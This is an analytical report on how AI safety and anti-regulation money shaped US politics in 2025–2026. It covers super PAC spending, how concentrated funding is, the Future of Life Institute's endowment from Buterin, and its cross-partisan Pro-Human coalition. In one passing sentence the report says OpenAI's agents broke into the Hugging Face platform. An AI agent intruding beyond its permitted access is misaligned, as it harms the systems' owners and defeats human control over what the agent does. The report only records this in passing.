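The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. These figures come from Sledge's investigation, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), which is summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher. He later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". As the losing candidate, he had an interest in saying so, but Leading the Future did become noticeably more cautious afterwards. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million.

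Smaller groups also joined the side favouring regulation. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that has rallied technology workers, spent $1.2 million on adverts against three candidates backed by Leading the Future. Gold (2026) reported in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that a group called Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million on adverts against senators in Ohio and Kansas. Both sums are smaller than FLI's 2025 marketing budget, but these groups could tell people whom to vote against.

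Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by the AI industry's super PACs lost in November, including the South Carolina candidate they spent the most on in the general election. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent $250 million in total. They won the races that were never in doubt, but most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

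In *The pro-human movement is winning*, FLI's head of US policy, Michael Kleinman (2026), claimed the result for FLI's side, saying that voters had chosen candidates who wanted to regulate AI and rejected those who took money from Silicon Valley. But money from Anthropic, itself a Silicon Valley company, helped candidates who favoured regulation. Democrats also did well generally in these elections, so many of the losing Republicans might have lost regardless of who paid for their adverts. The results suggest that a candidate can support AI regulation and survive well-funded opposition, but they provide very little evidence about whether FLI's adverts helped.

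## Whether the field's funding became less concentrated

FLI spends far less on politics than the super PACs, and its grants are small compared with those of the largest AI safety funders. Buterin's gift could still have made the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. Economists have a standard measure of that kind of dependence.

### The effective number of funders

The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated a market is. To calculate it for AI safety, take each funder's share of all giving, square the shares and add them up:

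H = s₁² + s₂² + ... + sₙ²

If one funder gives everything, H is 1. With four equal funders, it is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. The inverse, N = 1/H, is the effective number of funders, meaning the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. Small funders barely affect N. If one funder gives 70% of the money and thirty others give 1% each, N is only about 2.

The best recent figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, an online platform for small grants, last updated on 1 November. Many of the figures are best guesses. For 2025, the bulletin lists $409 million from Coefficient Giving, $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors, $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), $30 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, and a total of $32 million from four smaller funders. Coefficient's share of the $566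 million total was 72%, or 0.52 when squared. The other funders' squared shares add only 0.02, so H is 0.54 and N is 1.85.

Manifund left FLI out of its table. FLI gave $26.7 million in grants in 2025, which is the fairest figure to compare with other funders' giving. But Buterin's money also pays for FLI's own campaigns, so there is a case for counting all $46.2 million that FLI spent. This report's table shows both versions, on the assumption that FLI spends the same amounts in 2026.

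| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Total giving without FLI | $566 million | $1,852 million |
| Coefficient's share of that total | 72% | 54% |
| Effective number of funders without FLI | 1.85 | 3.03 |
| With FLI's grants | 2.02 | 3.12 |
| With all of FLI's spending | 2.14 | 3.18 |

One new funder can raise N by at most 1. If the newcomer supplies a share s of the new total, the index changes from H to (1 − s)²H + s². This is lowest when s = H/(1 + H), which makes N higher by 1. Raising N by 1 in 2025 would have taken $306 million, or 35% of all AI safety money. FLI's grants made up 4.5% and raised N by 0.17, or by 0.29 if all of FLI's spending is counted. Even if Lightcone had given away everything it owned at the start of 2025, N would have reached only 2.7.

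N rises much more in 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to Buterin. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million, without which N would be 2.4 instead of 3.0. The foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it is hardly independent of the AI industry, and by November it had still not published a list of these grants. Macroscopic and Astralis, a British foundation that pools money from more than a dozen donors, each expect to give about $100 million. FLI's grants would have made it the fifth-largest funder in 2025, but the same amount would rank ninth in 2026.

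Coefficient is also growing quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about twice Lightcone's last known assets.

These calculations treat each funder as independent, which is only roughly true. Coefficient directs some money from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives its "growing multidonor orientation" as a reason for its new name. Some of Moskovitz's money is also in other rows of Manifund's table. He gave $29 million of the SFF's main 2026 round and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a grant scheme launched by Habryka in July and unrelated to the Lightcone Foundation. Moving those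 two sums to Coefficient's row lowers N for 2026 from 3.0 to 2.9.

### What Weiss-Blatt's total includes

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and is a prominent critic of AI safety groups, published a map of the field's funding in October 2026 that gives a similar result. She attributed roughly $2.04 billion of the $2.88 billion total, or about 71%, to Coefficient. That is five times what Manifund lists for Coefficient in 2025, so the map must cover many years. N must be between 1.7 and 2, however the other funders divide the remaining 29%. Fortune (2025) reported her earlier estimate that Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried had together given more than $1 billion.

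The $2.88 billion includes capital that organisations moved to their own affiliates, so a list of grants can count the same dollar several times. Lightcone, for example, has given part of its founding grant from FLI back to FLI, which passed some of it on to outside groups. Each payment appears as a grant on a tax return, but only the last one paid for work outside FLI and its affiliates.

FLI's grant totals can make the field's funding look less concentrated than it was. FLI made $372.7 million in grants in 2022, but about half of that was only a transfer to Lightcone and FLF. Taken at face value, the total suggests that FLI was as large a funder as Open Philanthropy, or larger, since one estimate puts all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from 2017 to the start of 2025 at $336 million.

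Counting transfers between affiliates therefore makes AI safety funding look larger and less concentrated than it is. FLI is known to have sent $194 million to Lightcone and FLF. If Weiss-Blatt's total includes all of it, removing it would raise Coefficient's share from 71% to 76%. A critic who excludes the transfers makes the movement look less rich but more dependent on a single couple. The transfers do matter when estimating how much money FLI's directors control.

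### How dependent single organisations are

The same calculation can be applied to FLI's income alone. If all of Musk's $10 million passed through FLI's accounts, it was about three quarters of what FLI received up to 2020, and Open Philanthropy gave about a seventh, which makes N about 1.7. In 2025, when 99% of FLI's revenue came from Lightcone, N was 1.01.

By this measure, FLI has become more dependent on a single source, though one that its own directors mostly control.

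The SFF's funding, by contrast, became less concentrated. Tallinn was its only funder until 2026, so N was 1. In the 2026 main round he gave $34.1 million and Moskovitz gave $29 million, which raised N to 2. The SFF now depends less on Tallinn, but the field as a whole depends slightly more on Moskovitz.

FLI could not replace Coefficient as a funder of the research groups that both have supported. FLI gave Redwood Research $500,000 in 2023, while Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. At that rate, FLI's entire 2025 grant budget would fund Redwood for about nine months. FAR AI received $1.9 million from FLI in 2023. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* later listed Coefficient, the SFF and Schmidt Sciences among the funders. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation,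 which is nearly as much as Lightcone owned at the end of 2024.

FLI matters more to small advocacy and media groups. It approved $250,000 for Encode and $150,000 for Tarbell, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026), enough to pay several staff. But few groups can count on such support. In the autumn of 2026, FLI's only programme open to applicants was for people who make online content about AI safety. Manifund reported that FLI had also paused its PhD fellowship to reassess it.

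### Overlaps between the funders

Money has passed between the two patrons, their advisers and their grantees in both directions. Some of these sums were tiny.

| From | To | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | FLI | $1.9 million | Up to 2020 |
| SFF, funded by Tallinn | FLI | $0.5 million | By 2022 |
| FLI | Good Ventures, for a machine learning fellowship | $161,865 | 2022 |
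| FLI | Longview | $100,000 | 2022–24 |
| Moskovitz | SFF | $29 million | 2026 |
| Tallinn and Moskovitz | Lightcone Commons | about $15 million pledged | 2026 |

Kindora lists the grant to Longview as support for solving "collective action problems". Longview was then, or soon became, the second-largest funder in the field. In 2024, FLI also took part in an SFF round on computer hardware, alongside one of its directors.

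Funders also share their opinions of groups with other donors. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), the research group Forethought told donors that Longview and Coefficient had both evaluated it and were recommending it to people in their networks. The Herfindahl index counts those two as separate funders, but if their staff rely on the same information or have similar tastes, a group that one turns down may have little chance of funding from the other. FLI's directors make their own choices, and that independence is probably worth more to the field than FLI's 4.5% share suggests.

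Tallinn connects more of these organisations than anyone else. Besides his roles at FLI, Lightcone and the SFF, he is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates the safety practices of AI companies, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. He also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, a research fund, alongside the AI developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names him as one of the fund's philanthropic partners.

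The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says on its finances page that Tallinn, a past donor, follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other four directors. He has only one of the five votes, but he probably has more influence than that because he also funds many of FLI's allies.

### Stakes in Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, worth $124 million, in May 2021, the same month Buterin sent his tokens to FLI. Moskovitz also invested in that round. The main donors on both sides of the field therefore had a financial interest in the same AI company, and Lightcone may have one too.

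Coefficient tightened its rules in October 2026. By default, it and Good Ventures now donate any stake they take in an AI or biosecurity company to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that their AI policy grants stay independent of any financial interest in companies those policies would affect. Manifund's summary of the rule does not mention the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz bought in 2021. FLI's narrower rule bars donations from Anthropic but not investments in it.

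Anthropic's shares were due to start trading on 19 November 2026, which would make it easier for early investors and staff to sell them and give the money away. Coefficient is already preparing for "a potential wave of new philanthropic funding", though it does not say where the money would come from. A model on Longterm Wiki, a weak source, estimates the Anthropic wealth linked to effective altruism at $27 billion to $76 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion. Much of that money may never go to AI safety, but giving away 5% of the lower figure each year would provide $1.35 billion, more than Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026.

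Such a wave could greatly raise the effective number of funders, because hundreds of people would each decide where to give. But they would all have become rich from the same company, so a fall in its share price would hurt them all at once. A group that wanted to criticise Anthropic could find fewer donors who would welcome its request, even though there would be more to ask. Buterin's gift would then matter more than its size implies, unless Lightcone also has a large stake in Anthropic.

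### Whether separate money allowed separate positions

FLI asks for stronger limits on AI development than Coefficient's largest grantees do. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Coefficient's biggest recent grants went to research rather than to campaigns to stop companies from building more powerful systems. Redwood studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are trying to deceive people, Resolution works on alignment, and Epoch AI tracks the progress of AI.

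This doesn't prove that Coefficient's grantees are holding back. Research groups rarely campaign for bans, whoever funds them, and a funder can influence a field's positions by choosing which groups to support. The difference would be stronger evidence if groups doing similar work took different positions depending on who funded them.

The best test so far came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build AI that can improve itself while using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. Constantin (2026) wrote in *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that the signatories "rarely agree on anything about AI". They include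 the psychologist Steven Pinker, several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible.

Tegmark and Aguirre signed, as did Jason Van Beek, who leads FLI's government relations. FLI went further the same day in its announcement, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). In it, Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies", and Aguirre said the company should immediately stop working on AI that improves itself and push for laws that make its competitors do the same. The announcement quotes a line about curbing Anthropic's "political influence" that is missing from the published statement, so FLI was probably working from an earlier draft.

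Tallinn is not among the published signatories, and neither are FLI's other two directors. Still, FLI publicly attacked a company that Tallinn had helped to start, as its shares were about to go on sale. This is good evidence that Tallinn's investment does not determine what FLI says. It is weaker evidence that Lightcone's investments don't, because outsiders don't know whether the attack put any of Lightcone's money at risk.

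Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, claimed that some groups had been afraid of losing funding if they signed. He organised the statement, so he was in a good position to hear why people refused. But he also had an interest in explaining why well-known names were missing, and fear of a funder reflects better on the statement than disagreement with its text.

The fear was reasonable because the month before, on 3 October, the SFF had withdrawn a grant recommendation from a researcher over public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The organisation that runs the SFF's grant rounds had also said it did not want to fund work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Neither decision concerned criticism of Anthropic, and the Center for AI Safety was one of the outside groups the SFF consulted about contested grants. But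 a group waiting for money from Tallinn and Moskovitz could easily have decided that a statement with a mocking title was not worth the risk.

The best evidence against Hendrycks's claim is that Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, signed. Only four months earlier, Coefficient had announced its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million to Resolution. Irving evidently did not expect Resolution to lose the grant, or thought signing was worth the risk. But a group that already has a very large grant may feel safer than one whose application is pending, so his signature does not show that smaller groups were free to sign.

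No leader of Redwood or Epoch appears on the published list. Fear of Coefficient could explain their absence, but so could the work they do. Epoch wants people on every side to trust its data. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and investigations like that are probably harder for someone who has publicly condemned a leading AI company. The leaders may also disagree with the statement.

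FLI may have held these views before it had the money. The principles from its 2017 Asilomar conference already included strict safety and control measures for AI systems that improve themselves, and Open Philanthropy was one of its donors at the time. FLI has since moved from asking for controls to wanting a halt. The gift came between those two positions, but so did ChatGPT, the founding of Anthropic and a huge increase in AI capabilities. Many people with no endowment also became more alarmed over the same years.

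Several signatories lead groups that hold equally strict views without a backer like Lightcone. They include the leaders of PauseAI, which wants to halt the most powerful AI, and ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI companies, also signed. PauseAI US and Johnston had listed their projects on Manifund, where strangers can make small donations. Nate Soares signed as president of MIRI, which received about $4 million from Buterin in 2021, less than 1% of what FLI raised from the tokens he gave it.

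Groups could condemn Anthropic or demand a ban without half a billion dollars. But PauseAI also had less to lose than a group funded by Coefficient, since large funders had never given it much money that they could withdraw. FLI is unusual because it has both this freedom and a large budget. It employs more than 35 people and could pay for television adverts in five states without asking an outside donor to approve the message.

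## Allies on the right, in labour and in churches

Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some right-of-centre advocacy left the clearest gap for a second funder, and FLI has partly filled it with its grant to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. But FLI has worked harder at getting people who normally oppose each other to sign the same documents and appear at the same events, which grants alone can't achieve.

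### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds humans at almost every kind of thinking. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developing such AI would be safe and there was "strong public buy-in". Signatories could support the ban for different reasons and disagree about who would enforce it.

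The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. Two came from the populist right: Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and now the host of the *War Room* podcast, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed.

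FLI had its two most famous conservative allies before it held the meeting later known as the start of the coalition, but it still lacked organisations with large memberships, such as unions and churches.

### The New Orleans meeting

FLI gathered about 90 political, religious and community leaders at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans in late January 2026. Sources disagree about the date, but the best one is the organiser's own page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (FLI, 2026), which gives 26–28 January. Richardson's *Keep the Future Human*, an account of the discussions for the G20 Interfaith Forum, also places the meeting in January 2026. Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), which made the meeting public, put it in "early January". The Daily Perspective's *Strange Bedfellows* (2026), an AI-written article based on Nguyen's, put it in January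 2025.

According to Nguyen, the guests did not know who else was coming until they walked in. Those who spoke to Nguyen said Tegmark had invited them, and one had also been to an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. The guests could talk about the discussions afterwards but not reveal who had said what.

FLI's page lists participants from the Heritage Foundation, *War Room* and the journal *American Affairs* on the right, and from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Roosevelt Institute and the Progressive Democrats of America on the left. It also lists participants from the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest US union federation, from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and from several AI safety groups, including MIRI and PauseAI US.

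FLI had hired people to build these relationships. Its staff at the meeting included a labour organiser and a moral theologian who works as its US faith liaison. On the event page, the person in charge of its religious outreach called religious communities "influential avenues for change" that could help build bipartisan momentum. This description suggests that FLI wanted churches for their reach as much as for their views. Richardson reports that participants saw religious groups as essential partners because people trust them, but that many of these groups felt unprepared to deal with AI.

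At least six of the organisations FLI brought together have received its grants: Encode, Faith Matters, the Foresight Institute, the Center for Humane Technology, HITRECORD and the Federation of American Scientists. Many others, including Heritage, the American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, are not among FLI's known grantees.

FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. In 2017 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had endorsed its Asilomar principles. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's work on visions of the future, told Nguyen that leaving companies out this time was "a very deliberate design choice", because their size and money let them dominate such events. FLI had a similar advantage in New Orleans, where it chose the guests and wrote the first draft of the preamble. That draft appears word for word in the published declaration. Aguirre also used the preamble's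 main phrase, "race to replace", in his opening speech.

Even the least popular principle won the approval of 94% of those present. That is less surprising given that FLI had picked people who were already worried about AI, and that the drafting had started before they arrived. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, wrote that the coalition had drafted the declaration at several workshops and met in New Orleans "to ratify it". Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the drafting but could not attend. Still, FLI could not have made the Heritage Foundation and the Progressive Democrats of America agree on much just by choosing its guests.

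### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI published the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March 2026. It has 33 principles under five headings, which cover human control of AI, monopolies and other concentrated power, childhood and family life, personal freedom and privacy, and the legal liability of AI companies.

Some of the principles, such as labels on AI-generated content and safety tests for chatbots before release, are close to existing bills. The signatories go much further in others, where they call for criminal penalties for executives whose products cause catastrophic harm and oppose legal personhood for AI. The third principle repeats the October demand for a ban on superintelligence almost word for word.

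A parents' group that joined because of chatbots has therefore also endorsed FLI's most radical demand, a ban, as one of 33 items. The group may sincerely support the ban, but signatories to the conference version agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so a senator can't tell from a signature which of them the group would fight for.

The table lists some of the best-known signatories. The last column covers only grants that FLI has published, and most of its 2025 grants remain unidentified.

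| Camp | Signatories | Known FLI grants |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Institute for Family Studies, Ryan T. Anderson of the Ethics and Public Policy Center | Institute for Family Studies: $550,000 |
| Progressive or Democratic | Susan Rice, Ralph Nader, Progressive Democrats of America, Public Citizen | None |
| Labour | American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, AFL-CIO Tech Institute | None |
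| Religious | Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, Congress of Christian Leaders, Faith Matters | Faith Matters: $174,000 |
| AI safety and technology | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Encode, Center for Humane Technology | Encode: $250,000; Center for Humane Technology: $500,000 |

The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) counts 908 prominent individuals and 313 organisations. The individuals include Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to run Microsoft's AI division, so the industry was not entirely absent. The number of organisations means less than it seems to, because the list published with Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) includes a travel website, a house builder and several one-person businesses, and more than a dozen names appear twice. The coalition's political influence comes from perhaps twenty or thirty large groups.

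Some of these allies had reservations. FLI first told Nguyen that the AFL-CIO had signed, then corrected this to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The institute endorsed the five headings in its own statement, then listed eight demands that matter more to unions, including stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. It rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable and argued that the technology cannot replace the experience that many jobs require. FLI warns that companies are about to replace most workers, so the two disagree about how capable AI will become, though they can still oppose the same companies.

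By September 2026 more than a million people had signed the declaration. A large share of them probably signed through Ekō, a campaign group with 23 million members worldwide that took part in the New Orleans meeting. Ekō wrote in its petition, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), that the organisers had asked for help to make this "the largest public campaign on AI in history". It also attacked "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" for risking everything to make "the rich even more filthy rich". Few Republicans are likely to have joined through that appeal, and signatories could come from any country. The million signatures show that the declaration is popular with people who sign Ekō's petitions, but they are weak evidence of how many Americans, or how many conservatives, support it.

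### FLI's poll

FLI's poll is better evidence about conservatives. Tavern Research surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online for FLI on 19 and 20 February 2026. Respondents chose between two visions of AI. In the first, AI serves people rather than replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power and protects children, and companies are accountable for harm. In the second, progress is fast, governments avoid heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and testing, and markets decide what works.

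| | First vision | Second vision |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 80% | 10% |
| Harris voters | 89% | not given |
| Trump voters | 73% | 14% |

FLI gives a margin of error of ±4.7 points. A simple random sample of the same size, 1,004 people, would have a margin of about ±3.1. The poll's margin is larger because the pollster counted some answers more heavily than others to match the electorate. Roughly half of the respondents voted for Trump, so the margin for them is about ±6.6 points. Even at the bottom of that range, two thirds of Trump voters chose the first vision.

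The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. The first vision combines several popular aims, so a voter who cares about only one has to accept the rest. As FLI summarised them, neither vision mentions China or any cost of regulation, which are Republican leaders' main arguments. A voter who generally prefers human control might change sides after being told that it would let China win.

FLI's poll also asked about superintelligence separately, and 69% agreed with banning it on the terms set out in the declaration, while 9% disagreed. In the poll that accompanied the October statement, 64% wanted developers to hold off until they could prove that superintelligence was safe and under control, and 5% wanted the fastest possible development. The questions differ too much to show whether opinion changed between the polls, but the October poll shows that most Americans already agreed with FLI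 before the New Orleans meeting, the declaration and the television adverts.

Javorsky told Nguyen the poll confirmed that the principles were "actually resonating" with ordinary people. That is fair, but it also means FLI did not have to change many minds. It was trying to turn a widely held opinion into pressure on politicians, and a poll cannot measure whether FLI succeeded.

### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

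Tegmark spent much of 2026 talking to both the American left and right. On one day in late April, he joined a panel on AI's existential threat hosted by the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and appeared on Bannon's *War Room*, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Mythos rattles Washington, Wall St., and Westminster*.

On 15 September FLI brought Sanders and Bannon to the same stage in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs on AI* (2026) reported that attendees included the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, religious leaders, and parents of children who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Gordon-Levitt founded HITRECORD, one of FLI's grantees.

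Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". Bannon, who spoke next, said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". They agreed that AI companies have too much power and that Congress should act.

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reported that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, denying the party chips and access to American technology, before turning to regulation at home. Doing both would be hard because a technology blockade would make China less likely to agree to a treaty, unless the United States offered to lift the blockade in return for a pause.

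The declaration avoids the problem by not mentioning China. This probably helped FLI get so many signatures, but it leaves the coalition without a shared answer to the objection it hears most often from Republicans in power.

At the assembly, Sanders said he would introduce a bill the following week with the Democratic congressman Greg Casar to ban developing superintelligence. Such a ban was FLI's central demand, and Tegmark had appeared with Sanders five months earlier, so FLI may well have influenced the bill. But the bill was already public before the assembly, and both sponsors come from the left. FLI's conservative allies had not yet supplied a Republican sponsor.

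### The partnership in Florida

The clearest official result on the right was the partnership with Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis. At DeSantis's discussion of AI policy in February 2026, Tegmark complained that Sam Altman was offering Tegmark's three-year-old son a choice between "electrodes in his head" and never getting a job, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) newsletter. The following month, DeSantis told state agencies to work with FLI on counsellor training and a form for reporting harm, both of which deal mainly with companion chatbots.

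This can be traced directly to FLI, because the governor's directive concerned FLI itself. The effect is modest, since no AI developer has to do anything differently, but counsellors may learn to recognise people harmed by chatbots, and the reports could later help lawmakers or courts. DeSantis was already interested enough in AI to hold the discussion, so FLI probably influenced what he did more than whether he acted.

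FLI's Protect What's Human adverts had started only weeks before and did not run in Florida, only in five other states. FLI got its best result with a Republican official through a well-known physicist and a family-friendly argument, and the advertising budget had little to do with it. The money still helped indirectly by paying for staff who could write a training course when a governor asked for one.

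Florida's attorney general later subpoenaed OpenAI in a criminal investigation of whether ChatGPT had helped a man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. More than 200 chat messages in the evidence led to the investigation, and nothing suggests that FLI was involved.

### What would have happened without FLI

Conservatives were resisting the AI industry before FLI published either document. In July 2025, three months before the first document, the Senate voted 99–1 against the ban on enforcing state AI laws, and it would surely have rejected the ban without FLI. By the time of the New Orleans meeting, the Heritage Foundation had its own Center for Technology and the Human Person, and Bannon's programme had a technology editor. The teachers' union had also written its own rules for AI in schools. Weingarten told Nguyen that the union and FLI had been "on parallel tracks for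 quite a while without knowing it".

Pope Leo XIV also took a public position on AI well before the Future of Life Institute's staff visited him. He devoted his first encyclical, in May 2026, to the risks of AI, and the visit took place that autumn, according to the institute's newsletter.

Joe Allen, a former *War Room* correspondent who went to both the Manhattan and New Orleans meetings, told the New Orleans group that "no one is going to engineer a pro-human movement". He thought money and media could at most inspire one. Allen has a reason to say so, since he belongs to Humans First, a group that wants people to see it as a grassroots movement. But he was speaking to FLI's guests, who presumably didn't much want to hear that their host's money couldn't create a movement.

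FLI's money mostly paid for coordination. Heritage and the American Civil Liberties Union could each have criticised AI companies on their own, but neither had much reason to arrange a meeting with the other. Weingarten explained that a teachers' union can put some pressure on lawmakers over child safety, but lawmakers worry more when several unions, religious organisations and "allies on the other side of the aisle" make the same demand. Bringing these groups together takes months of phone calls that someone has to pay for, and before Buterin's gift FLI was a small group that relied mostly on volunteers.

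The contacts have also led to the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate alliance of more than 50 organisations that may not depend on FLI. Its co-founders include Aguirre and Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty, which sent someone to New Orleans and signed the declaration with reservations about its liability rules. The alliance plans to go beyond FLI's campaigns by coordinating policy work and helping to design AI systems of its own.

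It is harder to show that any of this changed how Republicans vote, since no known vote in Congress can be traced to the coalition. The alliance did directly produce a joint newspaper article by FLI and the Institute for Family Studies defending Utah's AI bill, and it was useful to have a conservative group telling the White House that it was alienating "its own voters". But one group was paying the other, and a hostile reader could easily find that out.

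In April, while discussing the danger to banks on Fox Business, Trump endorsed the idea of a "kill switch" for AI. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely, and the Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve had called in bank executives to discuss it. An off-switch is one of the declaration's principles, and Aguirre welcomed the remark, but Trump was much more likely responding to concern about Mythos than to the declaration, which was signed in March.

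The Pro-Human Assembly is weak evidence of FLI's influence for the same reason. It took place days after the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development, and after a former Anthropic researcher had publicly warned about AI going rogue. Sanders and Bannon would have been talking about AI that week whatever FLI did. A good test would check whether conservatives who joined FLI's meetings changed their positions more than similar conservatives who did not, but nobody seems to have done one.

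The most powerful Republicans have not joined. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, reportedly led the opposition to the Utah bill. Two days before the assembly, Trump said that "negative forces" were raising the dangers of AI, though he allowed that there could be guardrails. House Speaker Mike Johnson also accepted some guardrails but wanted companies to police safety themselves. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he told CNN. NPR reported that the House was due to vote that week on protecting households from higher electricity bills caused by data centres. The measure responded to voters' unease about AI but did not address superintelligence.

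The conservatives Hardin named in FLI's March announcement were broadcasters, scholars and church leaders, and none was a sitting Republican member of Congress. They can influence Republican voters without having to defend a vote in Washington. Members of Congress have more to lose. FLI's assembly may not have reassured them, since Sanders called Trump's "ignorance" about AI "truly embarrassing" in his speech there.

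## How critics used the donation, and Buterin's own break

While FLI was recruiting unions, churches and conservatives, opponents of AI regulation were telling the public that a few billionaires had paid for the whole movement. Buterin's gift gave these critics a second donor to name, though they named him less often than the size of the gift would suggest. In March 2026 Buterin publicly disagreed with FLI, which made him a more awkward example for them.

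### Two Politico stories

In 2023 few people outside FLI knew how much Buterin had given, and critics of AI safety funding named Moskovitz and Tuna. The New American, a right-wing magazine, drew on Politico's article about a "billionaire-backed network" and wrote that Open Philanthropy was paying AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It also accused "deep-pocketed companies" of spreading fear of AI to help their profits. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic gave that accusation some basis, although Open Philanthropy itself sells nothing.

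Bordelon's March 2024 article, also in Politico, focused on Buterin's money. It gave the amount as about $660 million, which was accurate as the paper value of the tokens but made FLI's remaining funds seem larger than they were. By then, FLI's directors could probably draw on between $150 million and $350 million, mostly outside FLI's own accounts. That was still far more than most advocacy groups ever have.

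### Weiss-Blatt's four donors and Sacks's two

By November 2025, Weiss-Blatt had documented hundreds of organisations that wanted strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, as Roytburg reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). Weiss-Blatt placed all four in the effective altruism movement and concluded that AI safety was a "top down" movement rather than a grassroots one.

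Her research supports the claim that a few people supplied most of the money. It doesn't show that they worked together, and two of the four don't fit the description well. Bankman-Fried was in prison, and his fund had collapsed in 2022 after less than a year. Buterin had made a single donation to FLI and had no say over how FLI spent it. The groups on Weiss-Blatt's map share a vocabulary, but that doesn't make them a single organisation. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the real picture was "more fragmented and less sinister".

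In a post on X that November, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on both AI and cryptocurrency, cited Weiss-Blatt and blamed Americans' distrust of AI on what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it. Roytburg, summarizing the post, names Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz as the network's funders, but not Buterin or Tallinn. Bankman-Fried, a convicted fraudster, and Moskovitz, a large Democratic donor, were probably the two most useful names for a Republican official to mention.

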